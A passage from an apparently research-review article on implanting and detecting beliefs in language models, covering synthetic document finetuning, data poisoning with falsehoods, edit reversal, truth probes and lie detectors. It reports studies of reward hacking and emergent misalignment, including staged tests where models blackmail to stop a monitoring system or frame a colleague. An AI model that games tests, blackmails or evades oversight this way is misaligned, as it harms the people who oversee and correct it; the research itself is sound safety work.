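Retracted scientific papers are the closest natural case, because publishers often leave the text unchanged and add a short notice. In rough early tests by the same group, some models repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. Those models may have been trained on copies without the notice, so these cases don't isolate the notice's effect.

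More natural labels have not solved the problem so far. *gabeorosan's shortform*, an informal follow-up, at first reported that naming a known fiction author or quoting an expert's denial reduced belief much more than the sentence "The document below is false." After criticism that testing a single claim couldn't show whether the model had learned to use the label, gabeorosan conceded that the difference came largely from phrasing and from the model learning to disbelieve that one claim.

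### Learning which sources to trust

A model might need to learn from experience that a label matters. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether this can happen in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions that gave famous people made-up names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the names of two sources.

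Separate training examples contained questions and answers about the made-up names. The answers always matched definitions from the first source, so the answer to what xyz did was "queen", and never matched definitions from the second. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on new definitions from both sources, then tested it on the new names.

The model answered questions better about names that the reliable source had defined. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the loss on both kinds of definition was nearly the same, so the first stage must have changed how much the model learned from each source. When the sources were 95% rather than 100% consistent, the model relied more on a source's record than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers. The effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

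This is the best evidence that a model trained by gradient descent can learn to weigh testimony, but the effect was small and the data were artificial. When the researchers asked the model directly whom a name referred to, definitions from a source it had never seen before worked even better than those from the reliable source, and the researchers can't explain why.

They also ran the experiment without the first stage, using "is" and "is not" in place of the random strings. Direct questions about a name showed that the model had learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements, but questions about something like the person's country did not. So even the ordinary meaning of "not" had only a limited effect on what the model learned. To make a warning label work, a developer would probably have to train the model first on many labelled claims for which believing the label improves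 later predictions.

### Mixing true and false text

A developer could try to set a model's confidence in a claim by choosing what share of the training texts assert it. The pretraining loss is a proper scoring rule, so if 60% of the texts assert the claim and the rest deny it, training should move the probability of the tokens that assert it towards 60%.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) ran a closely related test while studying misinformation. They paired each of 52 well-known facts with a plausible falsehood, such as Marseille being the capital of France. They wrote each fact and falsehood in many styles, then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on these texts.

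| Share of false text | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, at most about 64% |

Roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. Among the rest, the share of false answers was fairly close to the share of false text in the mixture. With 10% false text, the three-billion-parameter model gave 8% false and 64% correct answers, so 11% of the answers that matched either version were false. With 50% false text, a little over 40% of such answers were false.

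An average of 40% can arise because the model has graded confidence and is unsure about every fact, or because it has switched sides on 40% of them. The second explanation fits better because preferences changed suddenly during training after long stable periods and varied greatly between questions. The standard deviation of the logit difference (the logarithm of the odds between the two answers) was between about 3 and 6, and a difference of 3 means odds of 20 to 1. The proportion of false text seems to control how many facts flip more than how confident the model is in each, so a developer couldn't use it to set the model's confidence in one chosen claim.

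Churina and colleagues also looked for the layers in which the false answer overtakes the true one. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which answer that state favours. In the three-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the false answers gained their advantage mainly after layer 25. For the question of which animal runs fastest, the hidden states favoured "cheetah" until about layer 28 and then strongly favoured the false answer, "tiger". The researchers conclude that the model still retrieves the truth but fails to maintain it in the last layers.

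Two results give reason to doubt this. Averaged over all the questions, the middle layers favoured neither answer. The lens also strongly favoured "cheetah" at layer 0, where the state it reads contains no information from the rest of the question, so that preference can't be knowledge about cheetahs.

The researchers then copied hidden states from a clean model into the poisoned one at the last token of the question. This restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked best in late layers and helped less when the poisoned model held the falsehood more strongly. But a late state from the clean model already contains most of that model's answer, so we would expect copying it to help wherever the false belief is stored. The method also requires a clean copy of the model, which could be used instead of the poisoned one.

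Ordinary updates are also much less concentrated than the poisoned models' training, which ran for 12,000 steps on 52 facts. Early in training, the models could give explanations that supported their false answers, such as that helium has four protons. Later they still gave the false answers, but their explanations became fragmented and repetitive.

### Prior confidence and neighbouring beliefs

Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. A small experiment with Llama 3 models gave a similar result for beliefs related to an implanted claim. The researcher used SDF to implant three claims: the false baking instructions, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. For each claim, a truth probe assigned probabilities before and after SDF to 20 statements that the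 claim makes more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated statements.

| Implanted claim | Parameters | Probability before | Probability after | Change in related statements | Change in their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 3 billion | 0.27 | 0.80 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking | 8 billion | 0.09 | 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | 0.94 | 0.99 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | 0.85 | 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
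| Mathematics | 3 billion | 0.68 | 0.89 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8 billion | 0.40 | 0.94 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the larger model, internal confidence in the baking claim stopped at 0.47, although the documents asserted it without reservation. Confidence can therefore settle at an intermediate value, but nobody chose that value, and the related beliefs didn't change with it. In the smaller model, changes carried over to related statements more consistently, but some unrelated statements that should have stayed the same also changed.

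Statements with a probability near 0 or 1 moved more than those near the middle. This is compatible with the finding of Slocum and colleagues that implausible claims are harder to implant, because prior plausibility can predict where a belief ends up even if implausible beliefs move further. In the larger model, for example, the baking claim moved much further than the dwarf planet claim (0.38 against 0.09) but ended far lower.

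Some of the movement may also come from the probe. In the larger model, the probe's average gap between obvious truths and obvious falsehoods shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false claims, and to 0.75 after training on mathematical reasoning with no false claims. A smaller gap would pull extreme values towards the middle, but unrelated statements showed no such trend, so this can't be the whole explanation.

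### Asserting a claim while ranking the truth higher

A model's answers can also change completely while its internal belief moves only partway. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) took 12 recent facts on which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome and trained the model on a false outcome for each. They produced the training data in two ways. In one, they instructed a model to answer according to the false outcome and never admit that it was false. In the other, the instructions described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed the instructions before training.

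They then measured how far the truth still outranked the falsehood in the trained model's activations:

surviving belief = (average probe score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated text

A value of zero means the probe no longer separates the true outcome from the false one. Every trained model gave the false outcome in its answers, but how much of the original belief survived varied widely. The coherent story pushed most models below zero, where the probe ranks the falsehood higher. The bare instruction moved them less, and for many the probe still ranked the truth first.

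So training can produce intermediate values inside a model, and the framing of the data affects how far the belief moves. But the models with intermediate values stated the falsehood as flatly as the others, and those that kept more of the true belief gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often. A developer who wants a model to say "probably" would have to train that separately, for instance with the scoring-rule rewards used in preference tuning, but those rewards set confidence across many questions rather than for a single claim.

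### Undoing an edit

A developer who kept the original weights can easily undo an edit by restoring them. A LoRA update is a separate term, BA, so deleting it restores the old model exactly. Reversal is difficult when someone has merged the update into the weights and discarded the original, or when the model has since had other training that the developer wants to keep.

Direct weight edits can be partly undone. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* splits the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. In GPT models, the largest piece closely resembles the change that ROME made, while in Llama 3 the edit is spread over several of the largest pieces. As the researchers removed more of these pieces, the models gave the new answers less often and the original ones more often. The old association had evidently survived in the rest of the model.

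This method removes good edits along with bad ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to reverse only chosen edits. They shrink individual entries within the largest pieces, and learn which entries to shrink by imitating a model with those pieces removed, but only on the chosen facts. In a test on GPT-2 XL with ROME edits, removing the pieces entirely preserved the model's answers on 21% of the edits it was supposed to keep, compared with 74% for the selective method and 85% for re-editing the model. The researchers find that edits can be separated this way when their number is moderate. The method also needs another tool to supply the list of facts to reverse.

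There is much less evidence on reversing beliefs that came from documents. In the student project *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, Le-Cascarino inserts claims with SDF and then tries to reverse them, but its 34 questions are too few to establish how insertion and reversal compare. If prior plausibility matters as much as Slocum and colleagues found, restoring a true belief the model once held should take less training than implanting the false one did, especially where the truth still ranks above the falsehood in the model's activations.

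How the developer writes the new documents probably matters a great deal. A detailed account of the false claim with a warning at the top could strengthen the belief it was meant to remove. Documents that state the true fact and deny the false one in the same sentence are safer. Testing the model again after further training also seems wise, because in the Vesuvius experiment 150 denials suppressed the claim only while they stayed in the training data.

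## Evidence from inside the model

A model can state a falsehood even though its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, still rank the truth higher. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found this in models they had trained to give false outcomes. Tests of behaviour can miss it, because a model may have learned what to say in every situation that researchers thought to test. Researchers therefore also look for signs of belief in the activations.

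### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that sorts statements into true and false using only a model's activations. To train one, researchers run the model on statements whose truth they know and record the activations in one layer, usually at the last token. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b for which the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

gives values near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Here h is the list of activations, and w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The model's own weights don't change.

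Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose training gives w = (2, −1) and b = 0. If "Paris is in France" produces the activations (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 2.5 and p is 92%. If "Paris is in Spain" produces (−0.5, 1), the sum is −2 and p is 12%. Researchers can apply the same weights to a claim that wasn't in the probe's training data. If an edit moves the activations for "Bakers bake cakes at 450°F" from (−0.6, 0.4) to (1, 0.6), p rises from 17% to 80%.

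That 80% is not the model's confidence in the claim, because the probe was trained only on statements marked true or false. Choices such as how strongly training penalises large weights also affect how close p comes to 0 or 1. Many studies therefore report how well a probe ranks statements, usually with AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a fully reversed ranking.

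A probe might reveal a belief that a model's outputs don't show, because a model can imitate a different belief by changing its outputs without changing its internal representation of whether the claim is true. If its activations still encode the original belief, a probe trained on unrelated statements should detect it.

### Probing implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained standard truth probes on layer 35 of their edited Llama 70B models, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then gave the probes two answers to a question about each implanted claim. They counted an edit as successful only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false.

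SDF and prompting both passed this test for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones. Either method could make the model's activations for a false claim resemble those for known truths, and the activations for the true claim it replaced resemble those for falsehoods.

The researchers then ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model, and the test also covered 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained adversarial probes, which learn from the implanted falsehoods themselves. Each probe trained on 59 of the 60 subjects and classified statements about the remaining one, so a probe tested on cakes had seen other implanted falsehoods but nothing about cakes. Including implanted truths kept the probes from succeeding merely by recognising recently trained material.

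These probes identified most implanted falsehoods, including those that researchers supplied by prompt. They missed all the SDF claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. Slocum and colleagues call the missed claims linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, meaning that no weighted sum of the model's activations reliably separates them from true claims.

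That description is a little too strong. If a probe misses a claim, the claim lacks the feature shared by the other implanted falsehoods, but some other direction might still separate it. The three claims about recent events are better evidence than those about later events, which were barely edits, but three claims are very few.

### Why a detectable claim may still be believed

A model's activations could record where a claim came from, or what kind of text it appeared in, without marking the claim as false. Similarly, a person may remember learning one fact at school and another from last week's newspaper, and believe both.

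To find out what an adversarial probe had learned, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features that each tend to respond to one theme. Some features that pointed towards "false" responded to conspiracy theories or to errors such as calling Toronto the capital of Canada, as we would expect if the model disbelieved the claims. But the probe also relied on features for normality, which pointed towards "true". The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have been responding partly to their style.

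Another group of features responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a baseball thrown at 90% of the speed of light. This result is harder to explain away, because a model that stores a claim as something that would be true in an imagined world doesn't quite believe it, even if it can reason fluently from the claim.

When the researchers left out the 20 implanted truths, the probe could also use traces of synthetic training. It detected more of the recent events, though two of the five still went largely undetected. Such traces matter even if the model currently believes the claim, because a more capable model that knew about SDF might notice them and infer that the claim was false.

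### Words of doubt in the middle layers

A truth probe needs labelled examples and outputs only a numerical score. Sutradhar and Roger instead used a Jacobian lens to look for words of doubt in the activations. This method refines the logit lens, which Churina and colleagues used on their poisoned models. It multiplies the state from a middle layer by a matrix J before applying the model's final output step. J estimates how much each number in the final state would change if a number in the middle state changed slightly. This produces a list of the words that the middle state makes more likely, including words the model never writes.

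Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens on 24 general texts and applied it to Qwen3-8B. At each position, they took the ten highest-ranked tokens and counted how many were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms for falsity and confusion, such as "wrong", "mistaken" and "myth". They included Chinese terms because Qwen's middle layers often produce Chinese. The scores below are averages over layers 16 to 28, measured just after the model finishes reading a claim in its system prompt.

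| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The falsehood it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | Falsehoods from other models' training | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The results for ordinary SDF are the most convincing. Models trained this way still mark other false claims as false, but not the ones they were trained on, so the training can't simply have removed their ability to do so.

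The results for prompt-conditioned SDF are harder to interpret. When the researchers put simple false statements in the system prompt but outside the special field for claims, the original model scored 1.74 and the trained models scored between 0.31 and 0.34. Training had therefore removed most of the doubt about false statements in system prompts generally. Inside the field, the trained models scored almost zero. They may have come to believe the field's contents, or they may have stopped checking them. The score can't distinguish between these explanations because the lens detects signs of disbelief but not of belief.

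To check whether fine-tuning had merely made the lens inaccurate, Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new one to each trained model, and the results hardly changed. They also compared the lens readings with the models' behaviour on 80 facts. The trained models, which showed less internal doubt, kept a false claim through two rounds of push-back in 47 to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The link was weaker within a model. After reinforcement learning, the model more often gave up facts that produced more falsity words (a rank correlation of −0.37), but before it there was no relationship.

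### Changing an internal belief to change behaviour

So far the evidence is correlational. A probe or a lens could detect something that accompanies belief but has no influence on what the model does. Researchers can test for influence by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, did this with retraction, which they define as a model immediately acknowledging that an answer it just gave is wrong. They used requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", to which a model might reply "Hillary Clinton". They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separately, such as by naming a different birthplace. They then had three models with seven or eight billion parameters continue writing after the wrong answer. The models rarely corrected themselves. Llama 3.1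 8B retracted about a quarter of its wrong answers on one dataset, and Olmo 2 7B retracted only 1.5% on another.

Scores from probes trained on ordinary trivia and science questions tracked whether the model retracted an answer better than whether the answer was correct. The probes gave high scores to wrong answers that the model did not retract, as they did to correct answers, and low scores to correct answers that it retracted.

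To test whether this internal assessment causes retraction, Yang and Jia computed a belief direction for each layer:

v = average activations after right answers − average activations after wrong answers

They added a multiple of v to the model's activations at the last token of its answer,

h′ = h + αv

and left all later tokens alone. A positive α pushes the model towards treating the answer as right, and a negative α towards treating it as wrong. Negative steering made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, and positive steering reduced retractions almost to zero. Since v came from unrelated questions and had nothing to do with retraction, this is good evidence that models use the direction.

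Without steering, Llama stopped writing immediately after 74% of its answers on the politicians dataset, before it could correct them. Negative steering reduced this share to under 1%, and the model went on to add details such as a birthplace. Stopping early explains part of the failure to retract. When the researchers added just the word "is" after the answer, Llama retracted 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%, although the same change made no difference on a second dataset, which covered celebrities' children.

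Steering also changed the information that later tokens received from the answer through attention. Copying only that information (the attention values) from a steered model into an unsteered one raised retraction of wrong answers to 54%. Copying the attention weights, which determine how strongly later tokens draw on the answer, raised it only to 27%.

However, steering along this direction is imprecise. Only 52% of the answers that Llama retracted under negative steering were wrong, so it retracted almost as many right answers. Steering seems to change the model's confidence in whatever it has just said, whereas editing is meant to change a single factual belief. The effect also ends with the conversation, because steering doesn't change the weights.

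Fine-tuning was more selective. Yang and Jia trained Llama to follow right answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer". The trained model rejected 85% of its wrong answers, and 78% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Probe scores for wrong answers fell, which suggests that the training improved the model's internal assessment as well as its wording. The original belief direction still influenced the fine-tuned model. Pushing the model towards doubt made it reject every wrong answer, and pushing it towards confidence reduced the share to 28%. The improvement was smaller on other kinds of question.

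Yang and Jia conclude that a model fails to retract a wrong answer because it believes the answer is true. But they chose these answers because the model contradicts them when asked differently. A model that treats Clinton as a native New Yorker in one conversation and names another birthplace in the next has no consistent belief about where she was born. The probe shows how the model represents the answer at that moment, and that representation may change by the next question.

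### What changes when a model plays a role

Role-play is a useful comparison for editing because a model in character asserts many falsehoods that nobody has tried to make it believe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. For each character, they wrote claims that are now known to be false but that the character would have accepted, such as the belief of Darwin's contemporaries that an invisible aether carries light. They compared these with other falsehoods on the same subjects, which the character would have rejected.

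The researchers produced the characters by using a system prompt, by putting up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, or by fine-tuning the model on 300 answers given in character. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, first applies preference tuning based on a written description of the character's outlook, then fine-tunes the model on descriptions it writes of itself in character. The researchers also tested a model with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow from training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

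The researchers used truth probes to score the claims on a scale where 0 is the average for known falsehoods and 1 is the average for known truths. To test whether a model would stand by a claim, they wrote the claim as the model's own reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
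|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Its shift covers only statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, where the change was largest, while its two percentages cover 390 statements on 13 subjects.

Prompts and ordinary fine-tuning made the model speak convincingly in character but barely changed what the probes classified as true. With the system prompt, the model identified itself as the character in every test. After fine-tuning, it often withdrew a false claim when challenged, while still speaking as the character. A model that fluently asserts a claim after an edit may therefore only be playing a role.

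The role slightly affected the probes' scores. Falsehoods that the character would have accepted scored higher than those it would have rejected, for all 15 characters and under both prompting and fine-tuning. This could mean that the probe was measuring what the character would say. But when Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate the two kinds of falsehood, its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

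Plausibility also seems to affect the scores. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43, so they must have started at about 0.38. True statements from the same eras scored 0.86.

Open Character Training had a deeper effect. The model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did, and probes trained on the new model's activations also scored those truths lower. Probes trained on the original model's activations didn't show that drop. Training had rotated the truth direction, so a probe trained before heavy editing may misread the edited model, and one trained afterward may measure something slightly different.

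The Llama model with emergent misalignment defended falsehoods 56% of the time but true statements only 35% of the time. If it had simply come to believe the falsehoods, it should have defended them about as often as its other beliefs. Part of the training's effect may have been to make the model more inclined to argue for harmful claims.

### The case against reading probes as beliefs

The philosophical objection to truth probes is that they may detect something other than truth. Researchers label statements according to what they know to be true, then train a classifier to predict those labels from the model's activations. If true statements in the training data are also more probable, more helpful or closer to what the user asked for, the probe may learn one of those properties instead and still score well on similar statements.

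In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised practical and conceptual objections to using probes as lie detectors. Yang and Jia cite the paper on the failure of probes to work on unfamiliar material. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes and found evidence for some of these objections.

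The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered questions as itself and as characters who reject basic facts, such as a conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was staged. Most probes separated true answers from false ones well, but they could have done so by detecting the system prompt, because only the characters gave false answers. The researchers therefore placed both a true and a false answer after the same character's prompt.

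They also built tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In the compliance test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. These are AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
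| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score near zero on the compliance test means that the probe nearly always ranked a wrong answer that followed instructions above a right answer that didn't. Only one earlier probe, not shown in the table, scored above chance on this test, but it ranked wrong answers above right ones on several of the other tests.

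Role-play also makes it unclear whose belief a probe should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the default assistant's belief, because a falsehood misleads the user whichever character states it. Someone who wanted to detect the character's belief would consider the same scores a failure for the opposite reason. Training a better classifier can't settle which standard is right.

Another objection is that activations can contain information the model never uses. Under the working definition, a belief guides what the model does across tasks, so even a perfect classifier would show only that the information is available to the model.

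### Replies to the criticism

The steering results largely answer the objection that the models might not use the direction, since moving activations along it changed their behaviour. This evidence doesn't show that the direction represents truth in every setting, because a general tendency in the models to trust or doubt their last answer would produce the same result.

Yang and Jia also suggest why probes do badly on unfamiliar material. Researchers usually assume the model should represent every wrong answer as false, but a model may believe some of its mistakes. A probe that tracked belief perfectly would then score poorly as a truth detector. This explanation is plausible, but without independent evidence of which mistakes the model believes, researchers could use it to excuse almost any failure.

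Better training data at least partly addresses the worry that probes confuse truth with something else. The new probe in the table learned from facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Its training data also included questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that the probe could not rely on obedience or probability instead of truth. It scored at least 0.900 on the persona questions in all three models, whether the prompts differed or not. Its perfect score on the compliance test is less impressive, because the researchers designed its training data to keep it from confusing truth with compliance. In Gemma 4, one earlier probe did almost perfectly on every test of this kind but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. This suggests that there are probably other, unidentified confusions.

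A more modest reply is to treat a probe as one measurement among several. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what probes and behavioural tests show together, without claiming that the model literally has beliefs. Slocum and colleagues also combine probes with behavioural tests, and cite later work by Herrmann and Levinstein as one philosophical source for their approach.

### Where behaviour and activations disagree

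For facts implanted by SDF, behavioral tests and probe results mostly agree. Plausible claims withstand challenge and standard probes classify them as true, while the most egregious claims do worse on both measures. The agreement is looser for individual statements. In the role-play study, the fine-tuned model defended about 7% of the statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The score clearly helps somewhat in predicting what the model will defend, but a developer couldn't use it to determine whether a particular edit will hold.

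The evidence conflicts most over facts supplied in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues' standard probes classified these facts as true, but the models often abandoned them under pressure. The Jacobian lens showed many words of doubt when an unmodified Qwen model read a false claim in its prompt. In Sturgeon and colleagues' work, role-play prompts barely changed the probes' scores.

The prompts may explain part of the difference. Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for a specific claim, whereas the role-play prompts described a character's era and way of speaking. The models and layers also differed. But the compliance test suggests a more basic explanation. When a system prompt presents a claim as fact, agreeing with it is a way of following instructions, and a probe trained on plain statements can classify the claim as true because the model is complying. The lens is used to detect doubt,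 which can be present even when the model agrees. A model could represent a claim both as right within the conversation and as false, and each instrument would then detect only one of these representations.

This explanation would not undermine the probe results for SDF in the same way, because an SDF model has no instruction in its prompt to obey. The SDF results could instead arise because training on thousands of documents makes the false claim more probable and the probe responds to probability. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this by using examples in the prompt to make wrong answers more likely than right ones, and probes trained on plain statements still scored at least 0.98. The internal evidence that SDF changes belief is therefore stronger than the internal evidence that prompting does, even though standard probes gave similar results for both.

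## Later training and side effects

Developers usually continue training a model after they edit it, so an implanted belief has to last through that training. The belief should also change what the model learns from the training data, just as someone who believes that a thermometer reads ten degrees too high will draw different conclusions from its readings than someone who trusts it. Tests of belief depth can't check this effect on learning, because they take place after the model's training has ended.

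### A belief that didn't guide later learning

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, ran such a test using reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's tests without solving the task. In earlier experiments, models that learned to reward hack sometimes developed emergent misalignment, cooperating with malicious users or trying to undermine human oversight. Inoculation prompting reduces this effect by stating in the system prompt during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but it behaves much better elsewhere. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether SDF could implant the same idea beforehand and so protect the model during training that its developers don't control.

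They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The documents totalled 200 million tokens, about ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. In every belief test, including debates and hostile prompts, Llama 3.3 70B's responses were more favourable to reward hacking after training on the documents than before. Its assessments of its own reward-hacking outputs also became more favourable.

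The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the edited and original models on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that the models could learn to hack. They scored misalignment as the average of ten measures. Eight were ratings of conversations with an automated auditor, and the other two were rates of misbehaviour in staged scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. In the other, it could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

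The edited model became more misaligned than the original. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the original model's five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so if the documents made no difference, the probability that the edited model's runs would have the four highest scores is 1/126, or 0.008. When the original model was trained with an inoculation prompt, it learned to hack but scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

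Some of this gap existed before reinforcement learning. Training on the documents alone raised the rate of misbehaviour in the blackmail scenario from about 0 to 0.9, which adds 0.09 to the average of ten measures. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why, and they note that critics consider this kind of scenario unrealistic. These are the scores without it:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
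|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The same reinforcement learning therefore increased misalignment about four times as much in the edited model. On a repaired version of the problems, which the models could not hack, the edited model's misalignment score rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from learning to hack. The edited model learned to hack sooner, but the extra practice probably doesn't explain the larger increase, because a model that hacks on every attempt gets the same reward each time and almost stops learning.

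Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and misalignment. The sample they publish first describes a famous case of reward hacking as a warning sign, then argues that the warning was mistaken. A model could learn from thousands of such texts to associate the two subjects without learning the texts' conclusion. Negation Neglect involves a similar failure, though Jose and Stastny didn't test for it.

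Training the idea into the model's weights before reinforcement learning did not protect the model from misalignment, but the same idea still worked when it was in the prompt during reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompts reduced misalignment in the edited model too, although one of them was unreliable.

### Forming and overriding associations

In a second experiment, documents did steer later learning in the intended direction. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents claiming that models that reward hack tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Without the documents, learning to hack had not made the model noticeably more consequentialist. Training on the documents changed the model little at first, but once it also learned to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical judgements much more often.

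Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can form a new association that affects later training, but that the same amount of SDF can't override an existing association of comparable depth. They think pretraining teaches models that reward hacking and general misbehaviour go together, and suggest a few hundred million tokens may be too few to undo what a model learned from hundreds of billions or more. But the model's stated opinion changed easily, so belief tests were a misleading measure of the edit.

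Other evidence suggests that training on documents can create associations in a model. Jose and Stastny cite an experiment that used documents linking a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values. Training a model in one trait then also gave it the other. Anthropic reports that training a model on 41 million tokens of documents before alignment training made the alignment training more effective, whether it used 1,250 examples or 80,000.

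The distinction between forming and overriding isn't clear-cut because, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge, the inoculation documents also formed a new association, between reward hacking and helpfulness. The two experiments also differed in that the second set of documents described the behaviour that the researchers later measured. They used only one model, one set of coding problems and LoRA training, so a larger or more specific set of documents might have worked.

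The documents may also have been easy to dismiss as fiction. The sample document is a magazine article dated 2035, and the fact it is based on calls the new approach "a fictional framework." But the corresponding fact in the second experiment begins "In this fictional universe", and those documents still steered later learning, so the fictional framing can't be the whole explanation.

The implanted claim combines a factual claim, that reward hacking helps developers find weak tests, with a value judgement, that a model may do it. This is the experiment's most important limit as evidence about factual editing, because the model may have accepted the factual part and kept its old view of the rest. The experiment shows that a model can pass belief tests without the implanted belief having the expected effect on later learning. It doesn't show that the same would happen with a corrected date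 or price.

### Whether edits survive further training

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2026) studied whether the effects of training on documents last through the later training of a reasoning model. They used a model about the size of o4-mini and added midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that produces an assistant. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose a well-behaved action, another was trained on the same number about systems that choose a harmful one, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and answering questions, with no safety training.

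The documents made a clear difference only on multiple-choice questions about similar situations, where the three models ranked as expected. In most conversation tests, the two models trained on documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI reports that the effects of the harmful documents tended to disappear after reasoning training.

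The type of test seems to have mattered at least as much as the later training. Since both kinds of document could improve behaviour in conversation, the researchers suggest the documents mainly made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. These results concern model behaviour, and a factual belief might survive later training better or worse.

Edits may fade with later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which supplied the documents for OpenAI's experiment, cites research in which models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animals also lost their advantage after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. With direct weight edits, further edits alone can erase earlier ones.

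An informal report about facts is more encouraging. A commenter on *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a 2026 guide by Axel Højmark and Jérémy Scheurer of Apollo Research, says their team used SDF on Nemotron 3 120B after general midtraining and then fine-tuned it into an assistant. The finished model reportedly acted on the implanted knowledge and was as capable as a version without it. The comment gives no figures, and supervised fine-tuning is a milder test than the long reinforcement learning that commercial models go through.

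### Telling real things from invented ones

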